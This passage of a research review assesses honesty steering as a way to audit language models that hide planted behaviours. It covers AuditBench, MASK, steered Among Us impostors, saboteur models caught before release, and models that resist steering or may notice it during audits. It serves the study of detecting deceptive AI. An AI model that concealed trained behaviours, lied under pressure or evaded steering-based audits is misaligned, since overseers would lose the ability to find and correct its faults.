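| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0 |

The last three tools don't look inside the model. For each, a second model writes a varied batch of prompts, and the agent sees all the results at once. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where it had the raw text tool, it never tried it.

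Honesty steering made the agent's investigations worse. According to *AuditBench*, steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agent noticed the difference between the two replies and spent its limited budget on the false lead. On synthetic-document models with the weaker concealment training, the five tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but even there, success with honesty steering was 11 points lower than with chat alone.

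Another steering vector did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The researchers built it from the difference between openings that invite a confession and bland ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that". It isn't meant to measure honesty. According to Anthropic's summary of the benchmark, tools that use the model's internals help mainly on easier targets, and on the KTO models they lowered the agent's success by almost 4 points on average.

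These results depend on both the steering tool and the agent using it, so a better agent might get better results from the same vector. For example, it could learn to distrust a confession from the steered model until it had seen the behaviour in an unsteered answer. The benchmark also gives the agent ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. In a real audit, nine false accusations for every true one would be a serious problem.

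### A stronger honesty vector

Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their own honesty vector instead, applied with the target rule or the reflection rule. On the synthetic-document models, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs. They report rates of 35% to 39% with the benchmark's honesty vector on the same targets, and 42% to 44% without steering.

This big improvement shows that the poor result in *AuditBench* was not a general limit of honesty steering. However, the new result covers only the synthetic-document models, which are the easier half of the benchmark. Averaged over all its tools, *AuditBench* reports 51.3% success on synthetic-document models with weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. The new vector would need to be tested on transcript-trained models before anyone relied on it for a model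 whose training history is unknown.

On the synthetic-document models, raw-text continuation also found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. The new vector therefore roughly matches a tool that needs no access to activations. The vector would still be useful if the two methods found different behaviours, and a breakdown by behaviour would show whether they do. Text continuation seems to have an unfair advantage here, because these models learned their hidden behaviour from documents and the method has them write more documents. Honesty steering might compare better on models that learned from conversations, but that is only a guess.

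The reference figures are also a little uncertain. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 40.2% for chat alone on the models with weaker concealment training and about 11 points less for honesty steering, or roughly 29%, which is below the range that Herbster and colleagues quote. The *AuditBench* researchers had found that about 11% of their KTO training pairs mistakenly rewarded the model for writing the user's next message, so they corrected the data, retrained those models and reran every experiment. Herbster and colleagues may have used the earlier figures. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on a gain of more than 40 points, but if they also used the earlier KTO models, they would need to repeat the experiments behind that half of their result.

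### The same vector on other kinds of dishonesty

The vector comes from the original Llama, before any fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues used it unchanged in three other tests, with these results:

| Measure (%) | No steering | Target rule | Reflection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Crewmate wins in Among Us | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| Honesty on MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
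| Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | 40.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 |

MASK, which Góral and colleagues also used, tests whether models lie under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that many leading models lie on it even though they score well on tests of truthfulness, and that representation engineering can make them more honest. Herbster and colleagues' gains were largest when the model already knew the relevant fact or had it in the prompt, and more modest on questions about statistics. MASK is fairly similar to the scenarios used to build the vector, because in both the pressure to lie comes from the prompt.

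In the game Among Us, two impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates. Language models played all the parts, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The crewmates then won far more often. The most natural explanation is that the impostors gave themselves away, but they could also have lost by playing badly. Herbster and colleagues rule out poor play because they say both rules restore honesty without measurable loss of ability, but their own benchmark results show that the target rule badly damaged this model's general ability. The 80% from the gentler reflection rule is therefore the better estimate of what honesty did. The effect also appeared on Qwen, where the target rule did much less harm, so poor play is less likely to explain all of it. Reading the game transcripts for admissions, or steering the impostors with an equally damaging vector unrelated to honesty,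 would help show how much of the remaining gap comes from honesty.

In the last test, which is the closest to an audit, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers to other questions from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. The unmodified model scored 53.6% in the first test, so differences of a few points between experiments mean little. Steering raised honesty well above its original level but removed only 40% to 50% of the misaligned answers. A model can evidently be honest and still give harmful advice, so honesty steering would be a poor way to fix this problem, even if it is a good way to detect it.

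The result reported by Herbster and colleagues supports the claim that the original honesty direction still works after fine-tuning. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning did not rotate the direction. If fine-tuning had turned it by 37 degrees, a push along the old direction would still have 80% of its length along the new one, and could still work well. The weaker claim is enough for an auditor, who can extract a vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on a later version, without relying on the suspect model for the direction used to test it.

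### Why earlier results were weaker

A few months earlier, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, had compared ways of making dishonest models tell the truth. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature.) Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best in their tests. Herbster and colleagues report that steering reduced dishonesty by only about 15% in that study, compared with 60% for their own vector on MASK. The 60% is the relative drop in dishonest answers in the table above, from 46.4% to 18.8%.

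Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better contrast data, drawn from 50 scenarios, and a full sweep to find the best layer. This is believable, since vectors from only a few examples tend to be unreliable.

The two weak results also aren't independent. *AuditBench* took its contrast pair from Wang and colleagues, so a poor pair could explain both. The comparison would then be between one weak vector and one strong one, and the results would conflict much less about whether honesty steering works.

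But besides changing the data and the layer, Herbster and colleagues used new rules for moving tokens, pushed much harder, and took the vector from the original model instead of from each target. On MASK, a plain fixed push with their vector scored 77.1%, between the scores of the two new rules, so the rules can't explain most of the gain there. For *AuditBench*, they report results only for the new rules. A simple test would run each vector with a fixed push and with the reflection rule, on the same targets, and compare the results at equal damage to ordinary answers.

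The tests also differ. Wang and colleagues studied a varied collection of dishonest models, and a method that works on lies told under instruction may work less well on lies learned in training. Prompting remains the obvious alternative, and Herbster and colleagues do not compare their vector with Wang and colleagues' best prompts and fine-tuning on the same models.

### Revealing a belief or inducing a confession

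A steered model's confession looks the same in a transcript whether it reveals something the model already represented or steering just made the model more likely to admit to things, true or not.

*AuditBench* gives direct evidence of the second, since its steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. Herbster and colleagues' vector may have some of the same problem. In all 50 scenarios used to build the vector, the model has made a mistake, so the honest response is always an admission and the dishonest one is always a deflection. Without examples of honest denials, the data can't separate "be honest" from "admit fault", and averaging over more scenarios of the same kind would not help.

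The MASK results are evidence that the vector does more than make the model admit fault. MASK includes questions about facts in the world as well as the model's own conduct, and a tendency to admit fault would not explain why steered models answer the factual questions honestly more often. The vector probably contains both honesty and a tendency to confess. Adding scenarios in which a user wrongly accuses the model, so that the honest answer is "no, I didn't do that", would reduce the confession part.

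Another difficulty with planted secrets is that it isn't always clear the model believes them. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that trained model organisms often don't meet the basic condition for lying, which is believing the opposite of what they say. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might be lying, have changed its mind, or have learned the phrase as a reflex. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the written reasoning. These models would be a good test of honesty steering, since a vector that reveals beliefs should make a model state the verified belief, not just admit to something.

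When steering makes a synthetic-document model "confess" correctly, the model may be doing little more than recalling the thousands of training texts in which PRISM-4 shows the behaviour. *AuditBench* treats the models' readiness to confess before concealment training as a sign that they know about their own behaviour. They may, but a model that had only memorised the documents would also confess.

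The difference matters less to an auditor looking for leads. A confession that names the right behaviour saves work whatever caused it, provided that someone then checks for the behaviour without steering. The difference matters much more to anyone who wants to conclude that the model was lying, or that a model that admits nothing under steering has no hidden behaviour.

Some easy tests can distinguish between the two explanations. The auditor can accuse the steered model of something false, for example by asking a model that flatters users whether it secretly favours Russia. If it agrees to the false charge as readily as to the true one, its admissions carry no information. The auditor can also ask the model to describe its own habits without accusing it of anything, since a model that was merely being agreeable would struggle to give a detailed answer that later proves correct. The auditor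 should ask a clean copy of the model the same questions.

### What a changed answer is worth

How much a changed answer should worry an auditor depends on how often steering changes the answers of models with nothing wrong. Suppose that 10% of models have a certain fault, and that steering produces a telltale change in 85% of those. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a changed answer has the fault:

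P(fault | change) = (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × f)

where f is the share of clean models whose answers also change. For 1,000 models, this gives:

| | f = 5% | f = 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models with a changed answer | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Clean models with a changed answer | 45 of 900 | 423 of 900 |
| Probability of a fault after a change | 65% | 17% |
| Probability of a fault after no change | 1.7% | 3.0% |

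The example is invented, but 85% is close to the rate at which Herbster and colleagues' vector discovered planted behaviours, and 47% is the share of control questions on which AntiPaSTO flipped the answer in Clark's main test. Those questions were about things like favourite colours, and the model was small, so 47% is not an estimate of how often steering would wrongly implicate a clean model. If the rate were that high, a changed answer would raise the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to 17%, which is hardly enough to justify an expensive investigation.

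Asking many questions makes false alarms more likely. If each question has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model will produce at least one across 20 questions about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If an auditor flagged every model with any changed answer, only about 15% of the flagged models would be faulty, even if the audit caught every faulty model. This is the main reason to decide in advance which changes count.

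A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it also catches 85% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of clean models. The chance that a model failing both checks is faulty is then 97% in the first column and 77% in the second. It is better to run the second check with steering off, because another question to the same steered model will probably produce the same errors and raise the probability much less.

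The published results don't include a false-alarm rate. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so discovery rates on them don't show what an investigator would report for a clean model. Estimating the false-alarm rate would take little new work. Each model has only one of the 14 behaviours, so the transcripts would show how often steering produces a confession to one of the other 13. A model fine-tuned on only the 3,000 ordinary conversations would also be a useful control. Finding no false alarms in about 60 clean models would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

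### Audits before release

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so mainly developers would use it on closed models. They already carry out audits where it could help. Anthropic writes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that it uses AI agents to help with alignment audits of models such as Claude 4. In tests, those agents uncovered hidden goals and other worrying behaviour.

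Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on three models that had learned to sabotage the company and two benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the test is easier than *AuditBench*, and it doesn't isolate what steering would contribute. Including benign models is an improvement, but two are very few, since an audit that wrongly flagged 70% of benign models would still clear both about one time in eleven.

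## Whether steering effects grow with model size and capability

Steering would be more valuable as a check on alignment if it worked better on more capable models, because people find those models' answers hardest to judge. Clark expects this, arguing that internal representations become more structured as models grow, while human supervision becomes less reliable. But even if a larger model represents honesty more clearly, it may not respond more strongly to steering, and a stronger response may not give an auditor better leads. There is some evidence that representations become clearer with size. The evidence on how strongly models respond is conflicting, and hardly anyone has compared how useful steering is for auditing models of different sizes.

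### Clearer representations

Clark cites Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering for the growth in structure, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that coherent preferences emerge with scale. When preferences are coherent, a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The finding makes it more reasonable to look for stable values inside a large model, but it doesn't show that steering will work better there. A model with firm, consistent preferences might be harder to steer away from them.

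Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared how well they could read concepts from models of different sizes. Their method needs labelled prompts, as few as 64 per concept, so it is supervised. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f to recover the label from the hidden state x. They then find the directions that change the predictor's output most, by collecting its gradients over n examples in a matrix:

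M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If f depended only on the first of two coordinates, with a slope of 2, every gradient would be (2, 0) and M would be [4, 0; 0, 0]. The top eigenvector of M, (1, 0), would be the direction for that layer. The method retrains the predictor with more weight on the top eigenvectors of M, then repeats the process. A final predictor combines the readings from all layers.

On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, this method reached 93.8% accuracy using the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The same model reached only 60.0% when asked directly to judge the answers. On a separate truthfulness benchmark, the method beat GPT-4o acting as a judge when it used the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, but not with those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

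That fits the idea that larger models carry clearer information, but larger models also know more facts, and a detector can't read off a fact the model never learned. The model's family matters too. The best detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the best one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on every hallucination dataset.

### Results that favour larger models

UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* describes how Beaglehole and colleagues tested steering on 512 concepts with Llama and DeepSeek models, and quotes their observation that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". To steer a model, they take a direction of length 1, multiply it by a coefficient that they choose for each concept and model, and add the result at every layer and for every token.

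"Newer and larger" models differ in more than size. A newer model usually has different training data and different post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and either could affect steering. Steering at every layer also pushes a deeper model more times, so at the same coefficient, a model with 80 layers receives 80 pushes and one with 32 layers receives 32. Choosing a separate coefficient for each model reduces this problem, but then the results compare the best effect researchers could find in each model, not how the models respond to an equal push.

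The Pythia models provide a cleaner comparison, because their developers trained every size on the same data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured the effect of steering as the change in a target word's probability, and found that the average effect grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concept families rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters.

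The count of steerable families measures steering success only indirectly. A family counts as steerable when its score on a predictor of steering success exceeds 0.1, regardless of the measured effect of steering. The predictor correlates well with the measured effect (0.86 to 0.91 in the main tests), but the growth in the effect itself is better evidence.

Some of that growth could come from measuring effects as probabilities. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of a word. A word with a probability of 0.1% would rise to 0.7%, while a word at 10% would rise to 45%. If the right word starts near 10% in the larger model and near 0.1% in the smaller one, the larger model will look far more steerable even though steering changed the log-odds by the same amount in both.

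The effect of honesty steering grows little with model size where the results allow a comparison. Góral and colleagues' schedule, which spreads the steering over many layers, raised MASK scores by 17.1, 13.6 and 17.2 points on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gains were 6.5, 6.9 and 6.7 points. Góral and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure scaling, but the gains differ much more between the two families than between sizes within either family.

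### Results that favour smaller models

The best-known evidence that steering effects shrink as models grow concerns refusal. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions such as "Can you help me steal money?", where one answer refuses and the other complies. For each layer, they computed a mean-difference vector and rescaled it to the average length of the individual differences. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the probability of refusal.

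The largest change became smaller as the models grew. They fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve predicts a change in probability of 0.208 at 7 billion parameters, 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion. Almost all of the fall comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the fivefold increase in size after that lowers the prediction by only one percentage point. "Scaling laws" is too strong a name for this result. The curve has three adjustable numbers and the study has three model sizes, so a close fit isn't evidence that the shape is right. The curve also breaks down below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it predicts a change of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability.

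The fall between the two smaller models may still be real, and it has two plausible explanations. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the steered layer. The larger chat models may also have refused more consistently before steering, which would make the same internal effect look smaller in them. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of refusing would raise a 50% refusal rate to 73%, but a 95% rate only to 98%.

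A ceiling would also explain why Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a greater effect than steering toward it at all three sizes. At a probability of 95%, subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers the probability by 8 points, while adding 1 raises it by only 3. They explain the asymmetry in much the same way, since they think safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, but they don't apply the idea to the trend with size. Reporting changes in log-odds, as Tan and colleagues did for other behaviours, would help separate the two explanations.

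They also tested only one behaviour and steered only one layer at a time. They suggest trying longer vectors, or adding a vector at several layers. Herbster and colleagues got large honesty gains from a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a coefficient of 4, which shows that steering can work on a model of that size if the vector is large enough.

The results of a more recent study also favour the smaller model. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to produce examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers. They targeted toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. They extracted a direction for each behaviour in four ways, added it at every layer, and tried ten strengths. They scored each set of answers on what they call utility, the harmonic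 mean of how strongly the behaviour appeared, how coherent the text was and how varied its vocabulary was.

Size correlated negatively with utility in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. With only two sizes, this means only that the smaller model had the higher average utility in those 14. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in eight combinations and the 32-billion-parameter model in two, while the other six tests were inconclusive. If the models were equally steerable, about one of the 16 tests would be significant by chance at this threshold, so the models probably do differ.

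Varied vocabulary hardly matters for debugging, though it does for training data. But the smaller model also scored higher on behaviour strength alone, and on strength and coherence combined. The steering coefficients may have suited it better. If so, the larger model probably wasn't steered too weakly, because its answers to different prompts became similar more quickly as steering got stronger. Deshpande and colleagues warn that they tested two checkpoints from one family and that the result applies only to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They also describe the earlier evidence on scale as contradictory, which seems right.

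### AntiPaSTO from 270 million to 14 billion parameters

Clark's results for AntiPaSTO, the trained adapter for honesty steering, can support either conclusion. The table gives Steering F1 for AntiPaSTO and for a simple prompt, then the percentage of answers AntiPaSTO flipped.

| Model | AntiPaSTO F1 | Simple prompt F1 | Intended flips | Wrong-way flips | Control flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
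| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B* | 43.9 | 17.2 | 51.2 | 8.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-14B* | 25.7 | 8.3 | 36.3 | 9.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B* | 9.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 50.6 |

*Best of several exploratory runs.

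Scores fall as model size increases in both the Gemma and Qwen families with the default settings, but the largest model in each family has the highest score when the exploratory runs are included.

Neither comparison is fair. Clark developed the method on small models, so the default settings suit them. On the large models, most random starting points fail, and a configuration that works with one seed can fail with another. Picking the best run therefore inflates the score. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, about what Clark reports on smaller models, the best of ten would be about 9 points above the average. The gain should be larger where most runs fail. The successful large runs also used a different adapter, which changed 256 weight matrices instead of 64.

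Clark thinks the apparent dependence on size reflects tuning effort and hardware rather than a basic limit. This is plausible for Gemma, where the 4-billion-parameter model did badly and the 12-billion-parameter model did well. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model the same exploratory search would be an easy test.

Steering was also less specific in the 12-billion-parameter model than its scores suggest. AntiPaSTO flipped the model's answers to 68% of the control questions, compared with 20% for the smallest Gemma model. If the scores used raw flip rates, without Clark's weighting for confidence, the smallest model would score about 48 and the 12-billion-parameter one about 41. So the larger model did not clearly steer better even in its best run, and an auditor would have had more irrelevant changes to sort through.

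Simple prompting also scored higher on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 1-billion-parameter version, which reduced AntiPaSTO's lead from sevenfold to 2.5-fold. Clark's summary lists a prompting score of zero for Qwen3-14B, but the detailed results list 8.3, which would make AntiPaSTO's lead threefold.

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with AntiPaSTO than with a simple prompt, even after exploration. Clark cannot explain why, but notes that the larger Gemma model did much better, so size alone is not the reason. Honesty steering can work on Llama-3.1-8B, since Góral and colleagues achieved one of their largest gains on it. The problem may lie in how AntiPaSTO's training interacts with this model.

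### Training stages at a fixed size

Developers usually train a model in several stages before release, and these stages could change how it responds to steering. Clark tested this with OLMo-3, a family whose developers publish the model at each stage. The base model, which has learned to predict text, goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch includes explicit safety data, while the Think branch concentrates on reasoning about mathematics, code and science.

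| Model, all with 7 billion parameters | AntiPaSTO F1 | Simple prompt F1 | Intended flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruct branch after SFT | 1.8 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Instruct branch after DPO | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Think branch after SFT | 4.2 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Think branch after DPO | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 0.0 | 14.5 |

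Clark concludes that safety training makes models harder to steer but reasoning training does not. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output that catch an imposed persona. Such resistance to steering would be a serious problem for auditing, since developers give safety training to most of the models they release.

However, the evidence is thin. The scores range only from 0 to 6.4, about as much as AntiPaSTO's scores usually vary between seeds. The results have no measure of spread, so a rerun could change the order. Clark also describes the prompting baseline as close to zero, but a simple prompt scored 10.8 on the first Instruct model, higher than any steering score in this family.

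More confident answers could explain part of the pattern without any filters, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% needs a much larger push to flip than one at 55%. If safety training makes a model more certain about moral choices, its answers will flip less often even if the same push moves the log-odds just as far. The base model's score is also hard to interpret, because the test requires a yes-or-no answer and Clark suggests that the base model may not follow instructions well enough to give one.

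Even if the order doesn't hold up, the experiment shows how to study training separately from size. Two chat models of different sizes also differ in post-training unless the developer used exactly the same recipe for both, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Models that recover while under steering

A large model might also counteract steering while it writes. In one example from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward a feature for body positions. The model started writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, even though the steering was still on.

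The researchers tested five models on 38 requests for explanations, steering them toward sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the request. They set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Steering therefore disrupts each model to a similar degree, which makes the models easier to compare than a fixed coefficient would.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. This improvement rate was below 1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar improvement rate, 3.6%, so the behaviour does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

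The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. The choice of layer may also matter. They steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers to process the disturbance, compared with 13 in the smaller Llama and 24 in the largest Gemma. Some of this difference is unavoidable because large models are deeper, but steering every model at the same relative depth would have removed the rest.

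Most of the evidence suggests that reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, without it detecting the steering and resisting. The researchers gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, against about 50% under steering, so the steering mainly makes the correction worse.

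It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers compared three continuations, all under steering. The continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. So having relevant text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that limits the steering.

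There is modest evidence that internal features contribute to self-correction. When the researchers switched off 26 features associated with it, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they switched off random features of similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%, within error of the original. After they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. Imitating self-correction was evidently not enough to produce the ability, at least with this training recipe.

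*Endogenous Resistance* also cites Lindsey (2025) for evidence that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations, and that such abilities increase with scale. If large models could do this reliably, they might recognise when they are being audited by steering and change their behaviour. The test with off-topic beginnings is a reason for caution, because a model that remarks on something strange may only have noticed it in its own text. To test detection convincingly, researchers would need to ask the model about the disturbance before it had written anything that could reveal it.

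Explicit recovery is too rare to explain much of a decline in average steering strength. Even if every successful restart cancelled the steering completely, a rate of 3.8% would lower the average effect by only about 4%. The researchers counted only restarts that appeared in the model's output, though, so recovery without a visible restart could be more common.

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track when it goes off-topic raised its rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The effect of this instruction tended to be larger in larger models. An auditor should therefore check whether the system prompt contains a similar instruction.

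Nobody in this study steered toward honesty. If a model admitted to a fault under honesty steering and then wrote "wait, that's not right", it could be withdrawing a false confession or returning to a lie. An auditor would need to keep the whole reply and investigate both the admission and the retraction. The tool in *AuditBench* cuts steered replies off after 100 tokens, so it might miss the retraction.

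### Better leads for an auditor

A stronger response to steering can make an audit less informative if unrelated answers change too. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models have a fault. On a small model, steering changes the answer in 60% of faulty models and 5% of clean ones, so a changed answer means a 57% chance of a fault. On a larger model, the figures are 85% and 20%. Steering then catches more faults, but a changed answer means only a 32% chance of one. The risk is worth taking seriously because steering flipped answers to control questions in Clark's 12-billion-parameter model.

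The alternatives to steering also improve with model size. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, for example, prompting worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one. So even if steering gets stronger as models grow, it could add less to what an auditor can already get from a good prompt.

Steering could still become more valuable without becoming stronger, if people can check fewer of a model's answers unaided. This part of Clark's argument is easier to defend because it only requires steering effects to persist, not grow, in models that people can no longer check. Existing experiments can't establish that, because researchers still score steering against answers they know.

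The comparisons across model sizes also use open models. According to UC San Diego's account, Beaglehole and colleagues could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

### An experiment to separate size from capability

Size and capability usually rise together within a family, so comparing finished models cannot show which of them affects steering. Saved checkpoints from partway through training can separate the two. A large model that has seen only some of its training data may score about the same on general benchmarks as a smaller finished one. With at least five sizes and several checkpoints of each, researchers could fit

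effect = a + b·log(size) + c·capability

where capability is the score on a fixed set of benchmarks. If c is positive and b is near zero, models become easier to steer as they become more capable, whatever their size. If b is negative and c is near zero, something about size itself, such as depth, weakens the push. The researchers would then apply one post-training recipe to every size and repeat the measurements after each stage.

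Steering strength needs the most care. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three models with 1.7 to about 3 billion parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, probe directions needed coefficients roughly 20 times as large as mean-difference directions did to have a similar effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the useful coefficients for probe directions were less than a twentieth of those on the other two models. Using one coefficient for probe directions on all three models would therefore have made at least one look unsteerable or broken, even though the models are similar in size.

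A better comparison would sweep the steering coefficient on every model and measure the effects where general accuracy has fallen by the same amount, such as 3 percentage points. It should cover layers at the same relative depths in each model, and compare steering at one layer with steering at all of them. If one-layer steering weakens with size and all-layer steering doesn't, that would support the idea that the other layers in a deeper model outweigh a change made at just one.

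The choice of concepts can also affect the result. The same study found that surface features such as emoji use and punctuation style were harder to steer than more abstract concepts. A comparison across model sizes should therefore test perhaps ten traits, including honesty, so that a trend found for one trait, such as refusal, isn't taken as a trend for steering in general.

For each trait, the researchers should report changes in log-odds and the share of answers that move the wrong way. Comparisons with random and rival vectors, along with tests on a few hundred control questions, would show whether specificity changes with model size.

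Every model should get the same number of tuning runs, and the published scores should come from new seeds, not from the best tuning run. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, five seeds per model are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. Twenty seeds lower this to about 4. Running that many seeds takes a lot of compute with AntiPaSTO, so it would be sensible to start with mean-difference directions, which are much quicker to compute.

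To measure usefulness, the researchers could plant the same faults in models of each size and train clean copies on ordinary conversations. Investigators who didn't know which models were clean would then look for faults with steering, with a good honesty prompt and with ordinary chat. Steering would be more useful in larger models if its advantage over the prompt grew with size while its false-alarm rate stayed the same. This could happen even if the change in log-odds stayed flat.
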